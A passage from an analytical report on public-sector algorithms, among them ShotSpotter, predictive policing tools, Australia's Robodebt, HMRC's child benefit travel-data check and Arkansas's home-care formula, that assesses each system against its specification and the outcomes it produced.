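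The draft letter also announced a more useful step, a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are the most direct way to learn how many ordinary applications contain serious errors, because neither a caseworker nor a model chooses which applications to check. They also show which errors both miss, and for which groups. With a few hundred random checks before the launch, Smart Check's developers could have estimated the base rate of serious errors and set the threshold accordingly.

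## Policing: accurate alerts and forecasts that did not change outcomes

Amsterdam's model sent investigators more cases without finding problems any more often. With some police systems, by contrast, even a correct alert may lead to nothing useful.

### From a correct output to a useful action

A short formula gives the average value of an alert:

Net benefit per alert = (p × a × h) − c

- p is precision, the share of alerts that are correct.
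- a is the share of correct alerts on which officers act in time to make a difference.
- h is how much that action helps, compared with what would have happened without the alert.
- c is the average cost of responding to an alert, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a police force measures everything in hours of police time and each alert takes half an hour to check. With some invented figures for the rest, the formula gives:

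| | p | a | h | c | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | +4.0 |
| Most alerts are wrong | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Officers rarely act in time | 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| The action does not help | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A perfectly accurate system would do no better in the bottom row. A supplier can improve p, but a and h depend mostly on staffing and on what officers can achieve. Harm to other people also counts against the system, such as when officers stop and search a resident after a false alert, but it is hard to express in hours.

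### What New York's contract measured

ShotSpotter is a network of acoustic sensors that detects gunfire. Software classifies each sound, then an employee of the supplier, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter Inc.), reviews it, usually within a minute. If the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot, the police get an alert with a location. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began using ShotSpotter under a 2014 agreement and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023.

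The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, which the city's financial watchdog published in 2024, sets out the specification. From the 2021 renewal onwards, ShotSpotter had to detect 90% of outdoor, unsilenced gunfire in the areas it covered, and locate it within 25 metres. The contract calculated performance as:

Alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

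By this measure ShotSpotter mostly met its target. In 2022 it reached 90% in every borough except Manhattan, where it fell short in eight of the twelve months. In the first half of 2023 it met the target in all five boroughs. SoundThinking (2025) gives an average of 94% for 2024.

But the formula counts every alert as a success, including false ones. In January 2022 ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, which gave it a score of 84%. If it had also sent 78 false alerts for car backfires, its score would have risen to 90% without detecting any more shootings. The contract would have rewarded the company for inflating its score this way, though the audit gives no evidence that it did.

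The formula also leaves out most of the misses, because the police learn of a missed shooting only from a 911 call or an officer on patrol. SoundThinking itself cites research from Washington and Oakland in which only about 12% of gunfire led to a 911 call. If New York is similar, ShotSpotter could miss many shootings that the formula would not count.

The auditors therefore looked at how often officers confirmed a shooting when they arrived. In the eight months they sampled, the share was between 8% and 20%. For June 2023 the results were:

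| Result at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

If only one officer responded each time, officers spent about 427 hours on the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, or 3.5 hours for each of the 122 confirmed shootings. Nobody called 911 about 33 of those shootings, so they are the clearest cases where the police learned something new from ShotSpotter. Officers spent about 13 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts for each of those 33.

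An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. A gunman may drive away and leave no cartridge cases, and the NYPD pointed out that its figures don't include evidence found later. ShotSpotter's precision in June 2023 could have been anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was wrong, to 95%, if every one was right. Brad Lander, the comptroller, said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that false positives sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time", but his auditors had established this for only 5% of the alerts.

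The NYPD's main defence of ShotSpotter was that it should be judged by how quickly officers arrive. In June 2023, officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. ShotSpotter also took 43 seconds to process each sound, so officers would arrive 55 seconds sooner with an alert than if a witness called 911 immediately. If the witness waited two minutes to call, the alert would bring officers almost three minutes sooner. The department had not made this comparison itself.

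The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew ShotSpotter without a fuller evaluation. The NYPD disagreed, saying that losing it could endanger officers and the public. Lander refused to register the renewal in February 2025, but only because of procedural flaws, including an option for an extra year. SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for that option and that the company's contracts contained financial penalties for poor performance. The contracts did penalize missed shootings, but Lander had complained that they had no penalties for false alerts. Within two weeks SoundThinking announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

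New York's ShotSpotter therefore met its specification, except where it fell short in Manhattan, but it falls outside this report's definition because the NYPD never judged it a failure.

### Faster police and the same number of shootings

Chicago had similar results with many more alerts. The city's Office of Inspector General examined alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime* reports that there were 50,176, or about 97 a day, and that officers found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. Only 1,056 led to an investigatory stop that records could link directly to the alert. These figures describe what police found and did after the alerts, so they don't establish whether ShotSpotter had detected real gunfire.

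In *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024) used GPS records from patrol cars to study how officers responded to ShotSpotter alerts in Chicago and Kansas City, which both installed the system in 2012. In Chicago, officers stopped their cars at the scene after 74% of alerts, compared with 61% of 911 calls about shots fired, and parked about five metres closer to the reported location. They also drove the last 500 metres, the only part of the journey the researchers timed, 10 seconds faster.

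To measure the effect on crime, Piza and colleagues compared streets with sensors to a weighted mix of other streets that had followed similar trends beforehand. In Kansas City, police collected 30% more ballistic evidence in the covered area. In Chicago, the researchers estimated slightly more shootings in covered areas. Piza summarized the findings as no effect on fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings or other violent gun crimes in either city, and no effect on the share of cases solved. He later argued in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* that Chicago's decision to cancel ShotSpotter made sense.

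Responding to so many alerts also took officers away from other work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) studied ShotSpotter's staggered rollout across Chicago's police districts. They found that once a district had ShotSpotter, police dispatched officers to 911 calls 23% more slowly, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell. The formula's c therefore includes harm to people who called 911 about something else, which a contract that measures only gunfire detection doesn't capture.

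SoundThinking's best evidence of a benefit is an estimate by the University of Chicago Crime Lab. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* explains that the lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without ShotSpotter. The share of victims who died was about four percentage points lower on the ShotSpotter side. Applying that difference to the 2,124 shootings in covered districts in 2023 gives an estimate of about 85 lives saved a year.

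That would easily justify ShotSpotter's cost, but the estimate is uncertain. The lab estimated a roughly three in four chance that ShotSpotter saves lives on this scale, and published the result in a newspaper opinion article. With an overall death rate of 17%, about 360 of the 2,124 victims would have died, so saving another 85 would have cut deaths by nearly a fifth. Piza and colleagues found no such fall in fatal shootings, although their data ended in 2019. Chicago never used ShotSpotter to dispatch paramedics, so any lives saved would have depended on police reaching victims first.

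The company also lists six studies of response times, most of which found that police arrived sooner. One, from Winston-Salem, North Carolina, also found 24% fewer serious assaults and homicides in the covered area. In Pittsburgh, the city controller found that officers responded about five minutes faster but that ShotSpotter had not significantly reduced crime in recent years. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that the median response was 1.2 minutes faster during a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, but could draw no conclusion about gun violence.

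Together, these studies support the claim that ShotSpotter gets police to gunfire sooner. There is much weaker evidence that arriving a minute or two sooner prevents shootings, and it is still unclear whether faster arrival saves victims.

### Chicago's withdrawal and the argument over what ShotSpotter was for

Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, announced in February 2024 that the city would stop using ShotSpotter, and it stopped on 22 September, according to the City of Chicago's *Mayor Brandon Johnson Announces Request for Information (RFI)* (2024). He gave several reasons, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025). He called the system unreliable and prone to human error, and said there was no evidence that it had reduced gun violence as promised. He also said it led to overpolicing in Black and Latino neighbourhoods,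 and he blamed it for the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom an officer shot while responding to an alert in 2021.

Some of these complaints are about accuracy, and others would apply even to a system that detected every gunshot perfectly. This makes Chicago a less clear example than it first appears. The mayor judged ShotSpotter a failure partly because he thought it didn't work, and the city's published figures don't measure its performance against the contract.

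Larry Snelling, the police superintendent, supported the system, and the City Council twice tried to reverse the mayor's decision to cancel the contract. In 2024, the police and SoundThinking presented data to the council on alerts for which nobody had called 911, the situation in which ShotSpotter should be most useful. According to *Mayor says UChicago ShotSpotter study affirms contract cancellation was right call* (McDevitt, 2026), police responded faster to these alerts than to those accompanied by a call, but did not recover weapons, help victims or arrest suspects at a higher rate.

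After the shutdown, Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, compared areas that had lost ShotSpotter with the rest of the city. In the first nine months of 2025, violent crime fell 11.3% from a year earlier in those areas and 11% citywide. Homicides fell 32% in those areas and 28% citywide. His analysis, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, also found that police responded to the most urgent 911 calls 4.2 minutes faster in those areas.

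SoundThinking objected that Vargas had compared response times in summer with those in winter, when there is less crime, and had left out calls about gunshots. Both objections are sound. Response times also improved by two minutes in areas that had never had ShotSpotter, and most of the extra improvement in areas that lost it appeared only in December, three months after the shutdown. The seasonal objection does not apply to the crime figures, which compare the same months of each year. Vargas did not claim that removing ShotSpotter had caused the improvements. The crime figures support the more modest conclusion that the rise in violence supporters had predicted did not occur.

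They also disagreed about what to measure. SoundThinking wanted Vargas to look at response times for gunfire. He replied that he had used broader data because the company had sold the technology to the city as a way to "reduce crime", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). In Michael Jackson's terms, SoundThinking was defending the specification that the system detect gunfire and alert the police, while Vargas was testing the requirement that crime fall. The domain assumption linking the two was that faster police response would reduce shootings.

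Chicago may soon rely on that assumption again. The city asked for a replacement that would cover all of Chicago and report incidents within 60 seconds "with 95% accuracy". It hoped this would speed up medical help and produce more evidence, but the 95% figure measures only the reports, not those results. If the city calculates accuracy the way New York does, a replacement could meet the requirement even if officers confirm very few of its alerts.

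Nine companies had submitted proposals, but Chicago had still not chosen one by June 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*, 2026). In November, 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum. *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) describes a planned pilot in six police districts. Two weeks after the vote, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026).

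Other cities have kept their gunshot detection systems. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Phoenix renewed its gunshot detection contract for $6 million, Buchanan (2026) reported in December in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*.

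### The Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police had earlier tried to predict which people, rather than which places, would be involved in shootings. In 2013 they piloted the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom a statistical model rated most at risk of gun violence. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone got hurt.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), of the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it and compared what happened to both groups. They also checked whether the city's homicide trend changed after the pilot began, interviewed police leaders and observed meetings.

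The city's homicide trend did not change, and people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed than those in the comparison group. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The police were unsure what else to do with it.

The list identified people in unusual danger. Three of the 426 people on it were among Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the year after March 2013. That is 0.7% of the list, compared with about 0.015% of the city's 2.7 million residents, so people on the list were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed, though with only three deaths this is a rough figure. But protecting everyone on the list would have prevented at most three of the 405 deaths, and the evaluation gives no evidence that commanders protected anyone.

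If the specification was to find people at high risk, the list probably met it to some extent. But it did not prevent shootings, which was its purpose. The police stopped using the list and a later version of the model in November 2019. In an advisory in January 2020, Chicago's Inspector General criticised unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions. These criticisms came from a watchdog rather than the police, so they are only indirect evidence of why the police stopped using the models. They also suggest that both the scores and the way they were used were at fault.

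### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police ran two programmes meant to direct officers to the right people and places. LASER, which began in 2011, combined maps of areas with a lot of gun crime with a points system for "chronic offenders". *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) describes how the system gave a person, for example, five points for belonging to a gang and one point for every recorded contact with the police. Officers used the scores to decide whom to look out for. Stopping somebody could therefore raise his score and make another stop more likely, even if he had done nothing in between.

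PredPol was commercial software that used the times and places of past crimes to mark boxes on a map, each about 500 feet across, where crime was most likely that day. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared it with the police's own crime analysts. Officers in three Los Angeles divisions patrolled boxes picked by the algorithm on randomly chosen days and boxes picked by an analyst on the others.

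The algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that used its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. This is better evidence of a benefit than exists for most police software. However, several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, and officers may patrol differently when they know someone is studying them.

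The police department's Inspector General reviewed both programmes in March 2019 and found it much harder to measure their effects in everyday use. Nearly half of the people on the list of chronic offenders had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and officers had chosen people for the list inconsistently. He could count how long patrol cars spent in the places the programmes had marked, despite discrepancies in the records, but he could not separate the effect of those visits on crime from that of other changes at the time.

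LASER therefore fails the specification test, at least for its list of people. The department suspended the list in 2018 and ended the rest of the program in 2019, after the review. Police chief Michel Moore cited the pandemic's effect on the budget when the department dropped PredPol in April 2020. PredPol may well have met its specification, but dropping it for lack of money is weak evidence that the department considered it a failure. Critics had campaigned against PredPol for years, though, and it was easier for the department to cite the budget than to agree with them.

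PredPol's maker later renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking took over some of its staff and technology, and in 2025 was still selling both ShotSpotter and software that directs police patrols.

### HART and PRECOBS

Two European forces gave up their forecasting tools for more practical reasons. Durham Constabulary in north-east England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to predict whether a person in custody would commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or no offence in the next two years. People predicted to commit a lesser offence could avoid prosecution by joining a programme that addressed the causes of their offending.

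*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that HART was right about 63% of the time on new cases. Its designers deliberately made it overestimate risk because they thought missing a dangerous offender was worse than rating a harmless one too highly. Some of its errors therefore followed from the specification, though they could keep a suitable person off the programme. Durham stopped using HART in 2020, citing the resources needed to keep the model up to date and properly overseen. This reason leaves open whether the predictions had been useful.

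PRECOBS, a German program, was based on the observation that burglars often strike again nearby within days. When a burglary fitted this pattern, the program marked the surrounding area for extra patrols. Police in Baden-Württemberg began testing it in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in 2015. Gerstner (2018), in *Predictive Policing in the Context of Residential Burglary*, concluded that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate, and that it was hard to tell how much of it the software caused.

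A successful forecast is also hard to recognise, because if a patrol scares a burglar away, the forecast looks like a false positive. Checking forecasts against later burglaries would therefore make PRECOBS seem less accurate as patrols prevented more burglaries. The state stopped using PRECOBS in 2019, when burglaries had fallen so far that there was too little data for reliable forecasts.

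## Benefit rules that ran as written and were unlawful or wrong

Unlike the police systems, which produced estimates, Australia's Robodebt scheme and a 2025 check on child benefit in the UK applied fixed rules to government records. Neither used machine learning. Robodebt divided one number by another, and the British check looked for people who had apparently left the country and not come back. Both rules mostly ran as written, but they often gave false results, and Robodebt's rule had no basis in law.

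### How income averaging created debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and what they receive depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures, which come from employers, cover much longer periods. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, used these figures to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out the method:

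1. Take the person's employment income for the year from the tax office.
2. Spread it evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. Compare this average with the earnings the person reported for each fortnight.
4. Ask the person to explain any shortfall.
5. If the person can't, demand repayment of whatever benefit the average income would have ruled out.

Suppose a woman earns 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, the first half of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, with no earnings. If the tax record shows the job as lasting all year, the system sees this:

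| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings reported to Centrelink | None needed | $0 |
| Earnings the system assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She reported correctly, but the system treats her as having failed to report $1,000 in earnings every fortnight. Suppose for simplicity that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The system then calculates that she should have received $100 a fortnight instead of $550. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a false debt of $5,850. In the scheme's early months, the system also added a 10% recovery fee automatically if the person did not respond, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

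*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a very similar real case. Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data showed her working in that job for the whole year, so the system averaged her pay over the year and billed her for $5,874.53. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

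Averaging can also be wrong for people who claim all year, because benefits don't fall at a constant rate as earnings rise. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns $2,000 every other fortnight is entitled to nothing in those fortnights and $550 in the others, an average of $275. Averaging their earnings to $1,000 a fortnight gives an entitlement of only $100. But someone who earns $200 every other fortnight is entitled to an average of $525, and averaging gives the full $550. Glenn found that averaging helped some people and overstated the debts of others.

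The method works for people with steady pay all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits don't have steady pay, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

### Accurate on the information available

Glenn's report is also the best evidence that Robodebt met its specification. He examined the system's business rules and was satisfied that its debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS". About 20% of the people the department asked about a discrepancy owed nothing. Glenn objected to critics calling this an error rate, since the older manual process had a similar figure. The evidence is much weaker for Michigan's MiDAS, whose specification outsiders can't check.

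But this was only verification. When Glenn asked how many debts would be too large or too small because of averaging, the department said it had never modelled this. He lists five people whose debts the department reassessed after they produced better information. Together their debts fell from $16,211 to $1,210, and two fell to zero. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, so the typical debt was probably less wrong, but the department had no figures to show that.

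The designers did allow for the average being wrong, since anyone could correct it by entering what they had earned each fortnight. This safeguard depended on an assumption about people, of the kind van Lamsweerde calls an expectation. People had to receive the letter, realise that the department would average their income, and still have the evidence. Many could not do all of this:

- Ms B's letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years.
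- Mr S, a casual security guard, saw the correct annual figure on the screen and confirmed it. By doing so he unknowingly accepted averaging, and got a bill for $3,777.43.
- The reviews went back to 2010–11, though the tax office tells people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had since closed.

The department had legal powers to get payroll records from employers, but it stopped using them under the new system as one of the planned efficiencies. Benefit recipients, who were the least able to establish what they had earned, now had to do it themselves. If they didn't reply, the department treated them as having agreed with the average.

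Some of the harm came from ordinary mistakes. When Ms H sent in bank statements and an employment contract, an officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year. The department then mistakenly told her that she did not need to do anything more, and eight days later a debt collector demanded the full amount.

### The legal warning that disappeared

A public body may do only what the law allows, so every benefit system must be lawful. This requirement is usually left unwritten because people take it for granted. Robodebt is unusual because officials wrote down the legal problem and then left it out.

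*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), quotes the Royal Commission's findings on early warnings about the plan. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that benefits legally depended on people's actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with the law. The department's policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers in a memo that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed the memo on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

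By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they said no legislation was needed. They did not mention averaging, and they promised that the new approach would "not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared this proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman's office in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison. The ombudsman had concluded that the system complied with the law, but there is now little reason to trust that conclusion. His findings about the arithmetic are more reliable because they did not depend on the legal advice.

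In Michael Jackson's formula, the scheme had two false domain assumptions. One was that people earn evenly through the year, which made some debts wrong. The other was that the law allowed averaging. Because it didn't, every debt based only on an average was unlawful, even if the amount was correct. Checking the amounts, however perfectly, would not have revealed this. Some amounts probably were correct, because the later court settlement has a category for people whose averaged debts the government recalculated by another method, and who turned out to owe at least as much as it had taken from them.

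### How the scheme ended

The department investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year before 2015 and planned roughly 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people between 2015 and November 2019, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

The department had many chances to stop the scheme. It paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, then resumed it. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz drafted advice for Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but the advice did not reach Human Services promptly, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. In 2019 Human Services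 dropped a debt that Madeleine Masterton had challenged in court, and so avoided a ruling on averaging, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022).

The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for debts based solely on averaging. In November the government announced that it would stop raising them. In 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and promised refunds.

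The Australian government judged Robodebt, its own scheme, a failure, though later and less willingly than the deployers of England's exam grades judged theirs. Lawsuits clearly helped to force the decision, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits a Federal Court finding in late 2019 with ending the scheme. But the government eventually stopped defending averaging, unlike the Dutch state, which defended SyRI to the end. By cancelling the debts and refunding the money, it accepted that the results were wrong as well as unpopular.

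The first class action settlement, in 2021, paid about $112 million. After the Royal Commission revealed thousands of internal documents, two claimants tried to appeal against that settlement, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more. The Federal Court approved the second settlement in June 2026. It consists of $475 million for compensation, up to $60 million for administering it and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered.

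Most people whose money the government wrongly took can choose a fixed $1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring more but takes longer. The Department of Social Services expected the first payments before the end of 2026, according to its *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. The court heard that the last individual claims should be paid by July 2028. The two settlements total up to $660.5 million, on top of the refunds. The scheme was supposed to provide most of a $1.7 billion saving.

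### Missing return flights

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but after a first claim for a newborn, HMRC may not hear from the family again until the child is 16. It therefore struggled to find people who kept claiming after moving abroad.

*HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office. The Home Office compared them with airline records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks.

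Somebody with no recorded return flight may have emigrated, come home by ferry, or never left. Airlines submit passengers' details before departure, and the record remains if a passenger doesn't travel. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) describes two families whom the records showed as having left, although neither had travelled. One family's trip to a wedding in Norway fell through when the couple cancelled the ceremony, and the other family never boarded their flight to Italy because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

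HMRC knew about these weaknesses, and the Home Office had told it not to rely on the travel data alone. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first searched payroll records and removed anyone who still had a job in the UK. HMRC moved this check to the end of the process for the first full rollout, in August 2025, because the experienced staff were not available and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The results were worse:

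| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 13%, before payments stopped | 22%, after payments stopped |
| Otherwise found eligible | 34% | 37% |
| Found ineligible | 54% | 38% |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0% | 3% |

HMRC suspended payments to all 23,794 families as soon as it opened their cases. For travel to most European countries, it sent people a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel search went back five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC's agreement with the Home Office allowed the longer search, but HMRC had not planned it and noticed only after the rollout had begun.

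The later figures are similar. HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in September that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and 9,300 were not (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people investigated were eligible. The share of people flagged by the rule who were in fact ineligible was about 10% there and 40% in the rest of the UK. Many people in Northern Ireland fly out from a local airport, return through Dublin and drive home across an open border, so airline records don't show their return.

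Neither figure is exact. To clear the backlog, HMRC let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, so it may have cleared some who lived elsewhere. It also stopped payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible. The number of ineligible families fell from 9,600 in February 2026 to 9,300 in July as people challenged the decisions.

HMRC reacted much faster than the Australian government. Within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, it had brought back a simpler payroll check, restored 5,327 payments automatically and stopped opening new cases. It apologised, and by April 2026 had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. When it restarted the checks in March 2026, it searched payroll records first, added ferry and rail records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants travelling to Ireland. Families now get at least a month to reply before HMRC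 suspends any payment.

This last change may matter most. If about 40% of the people on a list are ineligible, that is a good reason to write to everyone on it before stopping any payments. HMRC had treated the pilot's 61% success rate, calculated after removing the payroll cases, as confirmation that immediate suspension was justified. Even without those cases, 39% of the families whose payments it stopped in the pilot had done nothing wrong.

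The child benefit check only partly passes the specification test. It found apparent absences of 12 weeks, as the two departments had agreed, but it searched five years of records, which HMRC had not intended. It fails the deployer test because HMRC did not judge it a failure. HMRC accepts that it made mistakes in using the data, but it repaired the process and made it part of its normal work. It still considers the match a success, and estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

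### Policy, technology and rules too simple to be AI

One objection is that these cases have little to do with AI. The AI Incident Database lists Robodebt and includes The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) among its reports, but Robodebt's calculation was a division, and being listed does not make it AI. HMRC says it used no automated decision-making, because staff opened each case and suspended each payment.

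The objection is right about the label, but the simplicity of these systems is useful for studying specifications. When a learned model fails, it is often hard to tell whether it predicted its target badly or had the wrong target. Poor prediction can't explain Robodebt's failure, because $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. The whole error was using that average in place of what people had actually earned. A model trained on past averaged debts could hide the same error, as Franglen's program hid the panel's prejudice, and the model's reasoning would have been harder to read. However, the two cases can't show how a system might find loopholes for itself, since neither system searched for anything.

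A stronger objection is that these were failures of policy. In 2017 iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* reported that the underlying technology was working properly. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland blamed the policies of the previous government, a political rival. Andrew Podger, a former senior public servant who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, called the scheme "a truly terrible story of maladministration".

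The best evidence for this view is that Robodebt began without the software. From July 2015, about a year before the online system started, staff applied the same approach by hand and investigated 100,000 discrepancies. At that pace they could have investigated about 440,000 by November 2019, close to the number of people who received unlawful debts. The comparison is rough because not every discrepancy led to a debt, but it suggests that once the department had decided to accept an average in place of payroll records, it could have done much of the damage without automation.

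Software still made the scheme cheaper to run and let the department plan for hundreds of thousands of reviews a year. It also removed the people who could see that a debt was absurd from the decision to raise it. So the view is mostly right about the cause, but it separates policy from technology in an unhelpful way, because the decision to average was both a policy and the specification. Programmers who treated that decision as somebody else's responsibility could build the system perfectly, and officials who treated the system as a technical matter could be reassured that it worked.

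The remedy for a faulty specification is to have someone examine its assumptions before anyone builds the system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation, that departments record the basis for their assumptions, and that agencies that automate decisions publish their business rules so outside experts can examine them. The last recommendation is also relevant to later software for aged care. A written list of assumptions might well have helped HMRC, where staff at a workshop dropped the payroll check without formally assessing the risk.

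It would have helped less with Robodebt, because the officials already had the warning in writing and left it out of the proposal. The Royal Commission recommended that officials attach the legal advice itself. This is stronger because ministers could then read the lawyers' own words, but it still depends on officials handing over all the advice they have.

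## Care assessments that staff were not allowed to change

Robodebt took staff out of the decision to raise a debt. In the home-care systems in Arkansas and Australia, a trained assessor still spoke to the person but could not change the amount of care the software calculated. Both governments wanted the same answers to always lead to the same level of care, whoever the assessor was.

The specification requires that two people with the same answers get the same level of care. Any fixed program meets it, including one that puts everybody on the lowest level, so a deployer can have perfect consistency without knowing whether any of the levels are right. The guarantee also applies only to the answers as entered. If one assessor records that a man dresses himself and another records that he needs help, the program may give him a different level of care depending on who assessed him.

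Consistency still matters, because when assessors use their own judgement, a generous one will give more help than a strict one to people with the same needs, and those people and their families are unlikely to find out.

### Arkansas's formula for home-care hours

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for carers to visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person got. In January 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, called ARChoices. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal Medicaid agency approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to allocate hours.

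The tool sorted people into "resource utilization groups" based on their diagnoses and answers to questions about their needs. Most people could get no more than about 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Hours now depended on a person's group, so a nurse could no longer add time for something unusual about a patient or household.

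Seven people with severe physical disabilities sued after their hours of help had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In that 2017 decision, the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. The plaintiffs said they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. People who sue over cuts are likely to have lost more than most, so the 43% is not a reliable estimate of the average change among the roughly 8,000 people in the programme.

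Some of the cuts were mistakes. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software left out problems related to diabetes, and that an error in how it coded cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, usually too few. The formula was still consistent, since these errors affected everyone with the same answers in the same way.

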